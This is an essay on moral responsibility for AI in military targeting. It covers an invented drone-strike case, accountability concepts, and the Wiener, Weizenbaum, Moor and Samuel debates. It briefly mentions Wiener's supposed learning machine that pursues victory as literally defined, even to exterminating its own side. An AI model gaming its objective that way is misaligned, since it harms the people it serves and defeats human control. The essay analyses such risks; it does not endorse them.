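# Responsibility for AI in Military and Security Roles, from Wiener to the Present Rules

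## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

When a machine makes a deadly decision, or helps a person make one, who is responsible for the result? The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this question in 1950, a few years after wartime work on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued over it ever since, and in 2014 states opened talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The question applies both to weapons that pick their own targets and to software that only recommends targets to a soldier. Armies now use such software every day.

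### The truck case

An invented case shows most of the difficulties. An army is hunting mobile rocket launchers in farm country. A surveillance drone sends video to a program that engineers at a private supplier trained on several thousand labelled pictures of launchers and ordinary vehicles. The program marks a flatbed truck as a launcher, with a confidence score of 0.91. The truck is carrying irrigation pipes. The mark, the nineteenth that hour, appears on an operator's screen as a box round the truck with two buttons beneath it. The operator looks for six seconds and presses "approve". A missile hits the truck and kills the driver and four farm workers.

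Nobody in this story wanted to kill farm workers or wrote a rule that pipes mean rockets. The program learned to associate the two from its training pictures, which included hardly any trucks with long loads. The supplier had quoted an error rate from trials on a desert range. The operator had approved the eighteen earlier marks and heard no complaints about them. The commander had told crews to clear each mark within ten seconds, because launchers drive off as soon as they fire.

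Six parties might answer for the five deaths:

- the programmer, who chose the pictures and the training method months earlier;
- the supplier, which sold the program and vouched for its error rate;
- the operator, who pressed the button;
- the commander, who put the program to use and set the ten-second limit;
- the state, which bought it and in whose name the army fights;
- the machine, whose output singled out this truck.

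### Responsibility, accountability and liability

All six, along with whoever ordered the pipes, helped to cause the deaths in the weak sense that the missile would not have hit the truck without them. This is causal responsibility, which is not enough for responsibility in the full sense. A person is responsible for an outcome in the full sense when others can rightly praise or blame that person for it.

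Philosophers usually blame a person for an outcome only if the person could influence it (the control condition) and could have foreseen it (the knowledge condition). Both conditions go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which excuses people who act under compulsion or in ignorance, but not people who brought the ignorance on themselves, for example by getting drunk. Similarly, an operator who never asked which objects the program tends to misclassify as launchers may be to blame for not knowing.

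In the truck case, the conditions for responsibility were divided among several people. The operator had at least formal control, through a "reject" button, but knew almost nothing about how the program errs. The programmer knew, or could have found out, that the pictures lacked long loads, but had no say over where the army flew its drones. The commander seems more open to blame than either, having set the pace and had every chance to ask for trials on farmland. Still, a commander who asked and got a reassuring number would have some defence. Some philosophers conclude that in some cases a machine does harm and blame seems due, but it would be unfair to blame anyone. They call this a responsibility gap. Others see the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little to a harm.

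Accountability, by contrast, is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, analyses it in terms of who owes the account, to whom, for what, and by which standard. On one view he describes, nobody can be accountable for something without also being responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in the 1990s that people can owe an account for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did, even where they did no wrong. Her usage suits the truck case better, because the commander owes someone an explanation for five deaths whether or not the inquiry ends in blame.

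In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders extended the word further by arguing that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. That seems to credit the machine with too much. Deleting a program removes a hazard, but the program has no duty to explain what happened, and the families of the dead would get no explanation from it.

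Who receives the explanation matters as much as who gives it. Lechterman borrows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between agent and forensic accountability. Agent accountability means that someone who holds delegated power answers to whoever delegated it. Forensic accountability is about establishing who did wrong in a particular event, by standards that bind everyone. In Lechterman's example, the World Bank answers well to the governments that authorise it and badly to the people its decisions affect. An army can be in the same position if the operator reports to the commander and the commander to the ministry, but the affected families hear nothing. So a government's assurance that its officers "remain accountable" is incomplete unless the government specifies who can demand an explanation from them.

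Responsibility also involves being able to explain the result. The operator can report that the score was 0.91 but can't explain why, and the supplier's engineers may not be able to explain it much better.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to accept punishment for it. It can exist without moral fault. In many countries, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injury it causes, however careful the maker was. Responsibility, accountability and liability can therefore fall on different parties. In the truck case, the commander might deserve the blame, while the operator has to explain the six seconds to an inquiry and the state has to compensate the families.

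Command responsibility is the legal rule that commanders must answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an operator's honest mistake may not be one. Before fielding a new weapon, a state conducts a weapons review to check whether its forces can use the weapon lawfully.

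### Programs, learning systems and weapons

How much anyone could have foreseen depends on the kind of machine. A fixed program follows rules that its makers wrote, such as "mark any vehicle longer than eight metres that carries four or more tubes". If it marks a pipe truck, an engineer can find the offending rule and change it. A learning system's behaviour comes partly from data or experience. The truck program is a learning system, and no line of its code mentions pipes. Its error is spread across a great many numbers that the training adjusted, and an engineer would learn nothing by reading them one by one. A learning system need not keep changing in the field. The truck program stopped learning before the supplier delivered it, but its error was still a surprise.

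Systems also differ in whether a person must approve the use of force. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Either kind may run on fixed rules or on learned behaviour. The Phalanx, a shipboard gun that entered American service around 1980, can fire at incoming missiles on preset criteria without anyone pressing a trigger, so autonomy in this sense is not new and does not require learning. The truck program is a learning system in a decision-support role. If the operator were removed and the drone fired at anything that scored above 0.9, the same software, with the same flaw, would be part of an autonomous weapon system.

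It is harder to say how much the operator's presence matters. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes a fictional strike and is useful because it starts well before anyone presses the button. Software flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, and the machine translation includes the words "launching soon". The duty translator is unavailable. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and rates the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy army at seven out of ten, exactly the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Then a drone's image recognition reports large boxes and "military-aged males" beside the trucks.

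A person gives approval at several points in that chain, each time based on another program's output. Airwars connects the three-minute limit with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The remedy usually proposed is meaningful human control, the demand that people have enough information, time and power over a system to be responsible for what it does. The truck's operator had enough power but not enough information or time.

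### The classical texts

The arguments are older than the technology in the truck case. The texts considered classical were published between 1950 and 2014. By then, much of the debate had moved to the Geneva talks.

- 1950: Norbert Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Can people hand a decision to a machine and be rid of the responsibility for it? In a 1960 article in *Science* Wiener added a worry about speed: people may be too slow to stop a machine once it has started.
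- 1960: Arthur Samuel, who had built a draughts program that learned from play, replied to Wiener in the same journal. Does a learning machine ever do more than carry out the intentions of the people who made it?
- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Are there decisions that people should keep from computers even if computers could make them? And who answers for a program that nobody understands any more?
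- 1985: David Parnas, "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems". Can anyone trust software whose first realistic test is the war itself? Parnas had just resigned from a panel advising the American missile-defence programme.
- 1996: Helen Nissenbaum, "Accountability in a Computerized Society". Why does it become so hard to find anyone answerable once organisations build and run computers together?
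- 2004: Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, "On the Morality of Artificial Agents". Can a machine be a source of wrongdoing without being to blame for it?
- 2004: Andreas Matthias, "The Responsibility Gap". Whom can we fairly blame when the makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do?
- 2007: Robert Sparrow, "Killer Robots". Is it permissible to fight with a weapon if no one is responsible for the deaths it causes?
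- 2009: Ronald Arkin, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Could a robot keep the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do?
- 2012: Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, *Losing Humanity*. Should states ban such weapons before they have them?
- 2013 and 2014: papers by Article 36, a British campaign group. How much human control must there be over each attack? The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through them.

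### Military use by December 2026

Military practice has moved quickly in 2026. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their adoption of AI and to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A month earlier, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Pentagon has also asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone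 technology. The command does not exist yet and needs legislation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 1, 2027 as the target for its first operational capability.

*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both sides in Ukraine fly AI-powered drones and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. The war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, has relied heavily on decision support. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to identify potential targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the number of American users. According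 to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the system's help in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds. Because many teams work in parallel, that rate does not show how long anyone looked at each target, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small".

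Sources disagree about whether such software makes strikes more accurate. The June memorandum credits AI with enabling precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths would not by itself prove that the software errs more often than people did, because the death toll also depends on the number of strikes.

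One strike from the first day of the Iran war resembles the truck case. It hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor notes that by late November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry. The public account comes from American officials who spoke to the press, as summarised by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Years earlier the military had listed the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and in 2019 American analysts recorded the change in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. On this account the error began with an outdated database entry, whereas in the truck case it began with a misread picture. But the dispute over who should have caught it is similar. Some headquarters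 staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

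## Whether responsibility can be handed to a machine

The headquarters staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records had left part of their own checking to software. Norbert Wiener held that people can give a machine this kind of work but not the responsibility for the result. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) came to the question through chess. He had sketched a chess machine that looked two moves ahead. The engineer Claude Shannon, who had proposed a better one, suggested that his design might lead to a machine for judging military situations and choosing the best move. Wiener took this seriously because government agencies were already trying to apply game theory to war.

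Wiener was also answering Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed his book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, which would predict how whole populations behave and work out the state's best policy. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity, but he feared that some people would use machines, "helpless by themselves", to tighten their control over everyone else.

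### Wiener's argument

Wiener argued mostly in stories and images. In the 1954 revision of the book, the argument comes to five steps:

1. A machine that makes decisions but cannot learn carries out its instructions to the letter, even where the person who gave them would have made an exception.
2. A machine that learns decides from its own experience, and nothing guarantees that its decisions will be ones its users would have made or would accept.
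3. With either kind of machine, people who let it decide without first examining how it works risk a result they never wanted.
4. Those people chose to take the risk.
5. They therefore remain responsible for the result.

Anyone who throws responsibility on the machine, Wiener wrote, will find it coming back "seated on the whirlwind".

The move from the fourth step to the fifth needs more support than Wiener gave it. The control condition is easy to meet, since the person could have kept the decision, but the knowledge condition is harder because nobody foresaw the particular error. Still, people can be to blame for harm whose details they could not foresee. Someone who fires a rifle over a hill is not excused by not knowing who is on the other side. On the other hand, a doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug is not to blame when one patient in a million reacts badly. Blame depends on whether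 the risk was reasonable and whether anyone looked into it. Wiener himself warned against letting a machine decide our conduct "unless we have previously examined the laws of its action", which implies that we may let it decide after a proper examination.

In the truck case, the argument implies that the commander and the state are more responsible than the operator, because they, not the operator, chose to rely on the program.

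Two stories illustrate the first two steps. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a dried paw for a sum of money and receives it as consolation from the company whose factory has just killed his son. The wish is granted exactly as he worded it, as happens with a machine that cannot learn. In the tale of the fisherman and the djinnee from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and releases a spirit who once meant to reward his rescuer but, after ages of captivity, has resolved to kill him. The djinnee stands for the learning machine. The fisherman is in danger because the spirit's intentions changed before they met, not because he worded a request badly.

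Wiener later blurred this contrast in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. If a machine learns to win a war game, it will pursue victory as the programmer defined it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the definition includes survival. He said he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or the Soviet Union was toying with the idea of using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

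The change makes it easier to say who is responsible. People who release a djinnee can plead that it had a will of its own, but a programmer who leaves survival out of the definition of victory has made an identifiable mistake. However, programmers must now think of everything in advance, and Wiener observed that people rarely get what they want that way. Instead, they compare each intermediate result with what they expected and turn back if something looks wrong. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished.

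Wiener advised keeping a person in the loop. He would have hated to ride in the first automatically steered car if it had no handle for taking over. For translation and medical diagnosis, he wanted experts to choose among the machine's suggestions. He had less faith in "failsafe" design, which makes a device fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting. Such design works only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. The advice about experts also fails for nuclear war, because nobody has experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. Wiener had also warned in 1960 that a person may be too slow to take over from a machine.

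### Machines as an excuse

Some of the people Wiener called gadget worshippers want to hand such decisions to machines because they admire speed and accuracy. He suspected that some also want to escape blame for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance, on superiors, or on a device that nobody fully understands and everyone presumes to be objective. He admitted that this motive was hard to prove in any particular case.

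Wiener gave several examples of people shifting responsibility elsewhere. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, relied on this kind of excuse at his trial. A firing squad gets some blank cartridges among the live ones. He predicted that the official who presses the button in the next atomic war will soothe his conscience in the same way.

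Some of these excuses are worse than others. Drawing lots can be a fair way to share out a terrible loss, and the sailors remain responsible for agreeing to it. The blank cartridges leave each soldier unsure who caused the death, but every one of them aimed and fired, so the uncertainty affects how guilty they feel more than how guilty they are. Eichmann could point to superiors who were also to blame, though their guilt did not reduce his. An official who blames a machine points to no other person who could take the blame, so if that excuse worked, the victims would have no one to hold responsible.

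Wiener extended the argument from computers to organisations. When an army or a corporation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that they are made of flesh and blood. A bureau that follows its rules to the letter can be as deadly as the monkey's paw. According to Steve Heims's introduction to the reprint, the theme was even stronger in the first edition. In that edition, Wiener attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, and called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings".

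If he was right, putting a person back into the chain does not solve the problem by itself, because an operator who must approve each target within ten seconds is being used as a machine part. Unlike a program, though, even a badly used operator can refuse, complain, or be punished by a court for carrying out an obviously criminal order.

### Weizenbaum's prohibition

Wiener allowed delegation on conditions, but Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that some decisions should stay with people under any conditions. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate a psychotherapist. Users readily treated it as an understanding companion, which prompted him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but "they ought not be given such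 tasks" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). He argued that even a computer's correct answers rest on grounds that no human being should accept.

A better computer would therefore not change Weizenbaum's mind. His first reason was that judgment is not calculation. Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding, a computation that can ultimately be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment and so includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

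Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeated the book's explanation of why a programmer could not add whatever is missing. He saw no limit in principle to the intelligence a computer might reach, but he argued that it would learn about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs. On this view, for example, a judge who weighs a defendant's remorse draws on their own experience of remorse.

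He also worried about how automated decisions affect the people subject to them. He pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and he feared that patients who got their therapy from a machine would come to see themselves as objects. He offered this as a belief about human culture, without a study to support it, and it applies more to therapy than to war.

Weizenbaum's main example from war was Vietnam. As Berry notes, he quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the officials who ran American policy "did not judge; they calculated". *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes officers who did not know what went on inside their computers but let them determine which hamlets to bomb and which areas to declare free-fire zones, where pilots could kill anyone. It also describes how, during the secret bombing of Cambodia, Pentagon computers turned true strike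 reports into false ones, which government leaders believed because they came from a computer. Weizenbaum noted that Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained of having become a slave to the machines.

The University of St Andrews' lecture slides on *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarise another example, in which no computer decides anything. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam, but instead of pressing the moral case, they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

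The free-fire zones are Weizenbaum's strongest example, because officers acted on lists whose basis they could not explain. But people had invented the zones and chosen what would count as evidence. In the Cambodian case, people ordered the deception, and the computer made it easier to believe. In the landmine story, scientists found it easier to make a technical proposal than a moral objection. These examples are good evidence for Wiener's suspicion that people hide behind technique, but weaker evidence for banning computers from particular decisions, because none shows that officers without computers would have chosen better.

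In an interview with ben-Aaron (1985), *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, Weizenbaum rejected two excuses that builders use to avoid responsibility. One is "if I don't do it, someone else will", which he said would justify any crime. The other is that engineers only make tools and can't know how others will use them. He agreed that a helicopter can serve as a gunship or rescue climbers, and that in an abstract society nobody could predict which. But in the actual United States, he thought it obvious that the military would adopt such inventions. He also admitted that while helping to design an early computer system for banks, he had never thought about its social effects, partly because the work was "too much fun".

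That reply meets the knowledge condition for military use in general, but it doesn't show that an engineer could have foreseen a particular error, such as mistaking pipes for rockets.

### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum's second reason for the prohibition was that no one understands the largest programs. He wrote in a 1972 *Science* article, which Berry also quotes, that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, and that nobody therefore has any basis for challenging it.

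Weizenbaum's complaint seems compatible with Wiener's view that responsibility always comes back to a person, because Wiener was asking who deserves the blame and Weizenbaum was largely concerned with accountability. Officers who bomb a village because it is on a list they can't explain may well deserve blame, but the villagers still can't get an explanation from them or show that the list was wrong.

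Rosenberg (1980), a student of Weizenbaum's, studied the problem more closely in an MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, and argued that the less people understand a system, the more they have to take it on trust. Their only alternative to accepting the computer's output uncritically is to redo the work themselves, which they seldom have time to do. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, had remarked that a well-paid man can't afford to spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in minutes. Rosenberg answered that people should not rely on a computer without justification when the decision is vital, as in military command.

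She did not think size was the cause. Her counterexample was MACSYMA, a very large program that solved calculus problems. Few of its users could have followed the code, but they knew the mathematics and could recognise a wrong answer. She argued that a system is comprehensible in the way that matters when it rests on a well-founded theory that its users know. Comprehensibility also depends on who needs to understand the system. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

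This is more useful than the blanket claim that nobody understands large programs, and Weizenbaum himself accepted the point. In a remark that Rosenberg recorded and Berry repeats, he said that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they model "very robust theories". Problems arise when people use a program where no such theory exists. For example, there was no theory of how to recognise a Viet Cong village from the data in a Pentagon computer.

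Rosenberg doubted that technical remedies would be enough. Proofs of correctness and tidier code help people understand a program, but not why an organisation uses it or whether it suits the problem. She wanted people to keep questioning whether a system should exist, and to scale it back where it left no room for human intervention. Her thesis relies on examples and contains no measurements, so it can't show how often people trust systems they should doubt.

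### Replies from McCarthy, Lederberg and Moor

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, was one of the targets of Weizenbaum's book. McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question a monstrous obscenity. In 1976 McCarthy circulated a hostile draft review that linked the book to New Left politics and to a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT. Weizenbaum dismissed the first charge as irrelevant and called the second "simply indecent". Two days later McCarthy answered with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976).

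McCarthy and Weizenbaum's quarrel involved a real disagreement. Judging by Weizenbaum's response, McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. McCarthy also observed that if a task is wrong in itself, neither people nor computers should do it, so a ban that applies only to computers needs its own justification. And he asked who would decide what computers should not do. Weizenbaum had written that those who know who and what they are need not ask what they should do. McCarthy found this menacing, because he thought that applying it to a particular case would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum replied that he meant the opposite, that people need no experts to tell them right from wrong. This does not resolve McCarthy's difficulty, because Weizenbaum gives two people who know who they are no way to settle a disagreement about a task.

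Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, was less hostile. In a review he sent to *The New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) accused Weizenbaum of obscurantism about the human brain and did not share his confidence in picking out dangerous inventions. Speech recognition might make mass wire-tapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. Yet he agreed that compassion and judgment draw on a lifetime of being human, and that moral decisions are a human responsibility. (Another Stanford reader, Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, also thought the book a useful challenge to sharpen moral criteria.)

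Lederberg's most practical remark was that a program that grows too complex for anyone to write out in full should be treated as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". People should not trust it just because they think they designed it cleverly.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor argued that computers do make decisions, since a draughts program examines the possible moves, compares them and selects one. He held that we should judge how well a computer decides by evidence, and that the kind of evidence depends on the decision. Some decisions have clear standards, so a racing tipster with a long record of winners need not explain how he picks them. Others, such as a professor's grades, have fuzzy standards, and the reasons for them count for more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that advised doctors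 on treating bacterial infections. It could explain its advice, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

Weizenbaum ruled out computer judges, arguing that they are outsiders to human life. Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting doctor, though an outsider, may treat the sick better than anyone in the village. If a computer supported its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, it would be hard to call its grounds unacceptable in advance. Moor claimed only that nobody could rule this out without evidence, not that it would happen.

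He also rejected the rule that people must always be able to override a computer, which directly challenges Wiener's case for keeping human control. If computers drove more safely than people and accidents soared whenever people took over, there would be a strong moral case for removing the override.

But Moor thought people should never let computers choose our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because we judge every other decision by them. He also agreed with Wiener about where responsibility lies. A computer may be causally responsible for a decision but not morally or legally responsible. He thought people must keep asking how competent a computer is, how anyone knows, and why it is better to use it than a person. He gave the example of a company that announces a computer has decided on layoffs, when the computer has only listed the employees with the least seniority.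 He noted that such mistakes or deceptions matter far more when computers help decide whether to launch missiles.

### A missile defence more accurate than its crew

A hypothetical case shows where these positions differ. A warship patrols a strait that airliners cross. Its missile defence system has three modes: the crew decides whether to fire, the computer decides, or the computer decides but a crew member can cancel the shot. The navy tests all three modes on the same 1,000 simulated radar tracks, 100 of missiles and 900 of airliners.

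| Who decides | Missiles missed | Airliners fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 10 | 9 |
| Computer | 3 | 3 |
| Computer, with crew veto | 12 | 2 |

The navy lets the computer decide alone. Eight months later, it shoots down an airliner.

Moor's approach handles the first comparison well. A track either is or is not a missile, so the standard is clear, and the computer makes fewer errors of both kinds than the crew. The approach is harder to apply to the veto, which spares one airliner but lets nine more missiles through. The veto is worth having if shooting down an airliner is more than nine times as bad as missing a missile. The trial can't determine how much worse one error is than the other, because that depends on the priorities that Moor reserved for people.

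Such a number is built into the computer's own rule for firing, whether or not anyone chose it. Let *p* be the computer's estimate of the probability that a track is a missile, *M* the harm done by missing a missile, and *A* the harm done by shooting down an airliner. Holding fire has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Firing does less harm on average when

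*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If a computer is set to fire whenever it estimates a probability above 0.5 that an aircraft is hostile, the setting implies that shooting down an airliner is as bad as failing to stop an attacker. A threshold of 0.9 implies that shooting down the airliner is nine times worse. An engineer who picks 0.5 to minimize total errors has made a moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

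This illustrates Deborah Johnson's (2025) objection to Moor. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, she argues that people cannot keep the choice of values away from computers, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. Moor has a partial answer in the ship's case, because the navy can set the threshold itself, provided that someone explains what it means. In a program with thousands of learned settings, it would be much harder to find every place where one harm has been weighed against another.

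Weizenbaum's prohibition does worst here. He named judges and psychiatrists rather than gunners, but he also wrote with alarm of a "fully automated battlefield". If the navy keeps the decision with the crew on principle, it accepts seven more missed missiles and six more airliners fired on in every 1,000 tracks. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives a reply that a defender could use. It argues that computers' decisions can be objectionable without being worse, because they are different in nature, made without understanding the gravity of killing. That may be true, but a gunner with a few seconds and the same radar track has little chance to use that understanding, and the passengers have more to gain from accuracy. The prohibition is more plausible where the standards are vague, as when someone must decide whether destroying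 a headquarters justifies killing the families next door.

Rosenberg's test separates the system's interception of missiles from its identification of targets. Predicting where a missile will be in four seconds relies on physics, and an officer who knows the physics can spot an absurd answer. Telling a missile from an airliner depends on what pilots and enemies do, for which no comparable theory exists. Trusting the interception is therefore no reason to trust the identification. Lederberg's warning also applies to identification, since simulated tracks do not yet count as experience.

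Wiener's argument makes the officers who chose automatic operation responsible for what happened to the airliner. The trial also suggests that his handle could be a decision about when to switch the computer on, rather than a veto over each shot. The computer could then stay off while airliners are due and no attack is likely.

How much blame the officers deserve depends on what they did beforehand. If they studied both kinds of error, set the threshold deliberately and limited when the computer could fire, they took a reasonable risk. They still owe the families an explanation, and the state may owe compensation, but Wiener's argument gives little reason to blame them. If they heard only that the computer was "more accurate than the crew", they are to blame for not asking more.

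## Whether a learning machine does only what its makers put into it

A navy can test a missile defence before switching it on because the system's firing rule does not change. In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed in *Science* about machines that change their own rules with experience. Wiener thought the makers of such a machine lose some control over it. Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written the checkers (draughts) program that Wiener used as his main example, thought Wiener was describing magic.

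### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can go beyond some of its designers' limits, which can make it dangerous as well as effective. He rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People who held this belief concluded that a machine must always remain open to human interference, and they scoffed at the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

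Wiener's evidence was that checkers programs that learn could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People who had played them reported original tactics. Wiener wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. The word "completely" limits his claim to a partial loss of control. He thought that we could perhaps work out any machine's behaviour eventually, but that it might take years or generations.

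Wiener compared the problem to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Similarly, a programmer who wants a checkers program to make better moves than their own can't also insist that it make the moves they would have chosen.

Samuel replied that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in the excerpts printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who denies this must believe in magic, or else believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. (Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about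 old fears of new technology, gives a fuller version of the key sentence, which includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".)

Samuel's dilemma is an argument against the idea that the machine wants something, a reading Wiener invited by talking of genies and slaves. But Wiener's claim about control doesn't require the machine to have a will, since a person who starts a landslide can't steer it even though it has no will.

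The phrase "put in" also has two meanings. If it means that everything the machine does results from its program and the data it has received, Samuel was right, but his claim is nearly a truism. If it means that the programmer intended or expected everything the machine does, he was wrong even about his own program. The first meaning was enough to show that the machine has no will, but he needed something closer to the second to show that the programmer intended every output.

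Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani on an early paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He objected in a draft to "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet he approved of Wiener's statement in the early paper that the machine's dangers are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The two men largely agreed on who deserves the blame, but disagreed about how much a maker can know and prevent.

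### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel had described the program a year before the exchange. Like a human player, it looked a few moves ahead and judged the positions it might reach. As Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explains, it gave each position a score by measuring a number of features, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

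Here each *f* is a feature, such as how many more moves one side has than the other, and each *w* is the weight on that feature. The program then worked backwards from the positions it had scored, assuming that its opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program, and played the move with the best result.

A game of checkers is far too long to calculate to the end, so the program needed a way to judge its weights before it had won or lost. Samuel used the fact that a score based on looking ahead is more reliable than a score for the position on the board. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for the previous position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the program had undervalued the earlier position, so it gave more weight to the features that had counted in that position's favour, and if the later score was lower,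 it gave them less.

The program kept a running record *C* of how well each feature had predicted these corrections:

*C*(new) = *C*(old) + (*s* − *C*(old)) / *N*

where *s* is +1 if the feature had pointed the same way as the correction and −1 if it had pointed the other way. *N* started at 16 and rose in steps to 256, so that single moves gradually mattered less. For example, a feature with a record of 0.20 that pointed the right way early on would rise to 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25. The feature with the strongest record got the largest weight. One with a third of that record got an eighth of the weight.

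Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. It replaced any feature that repeatedly ranked last with another from the reserve list. To practise, it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor way of playing.

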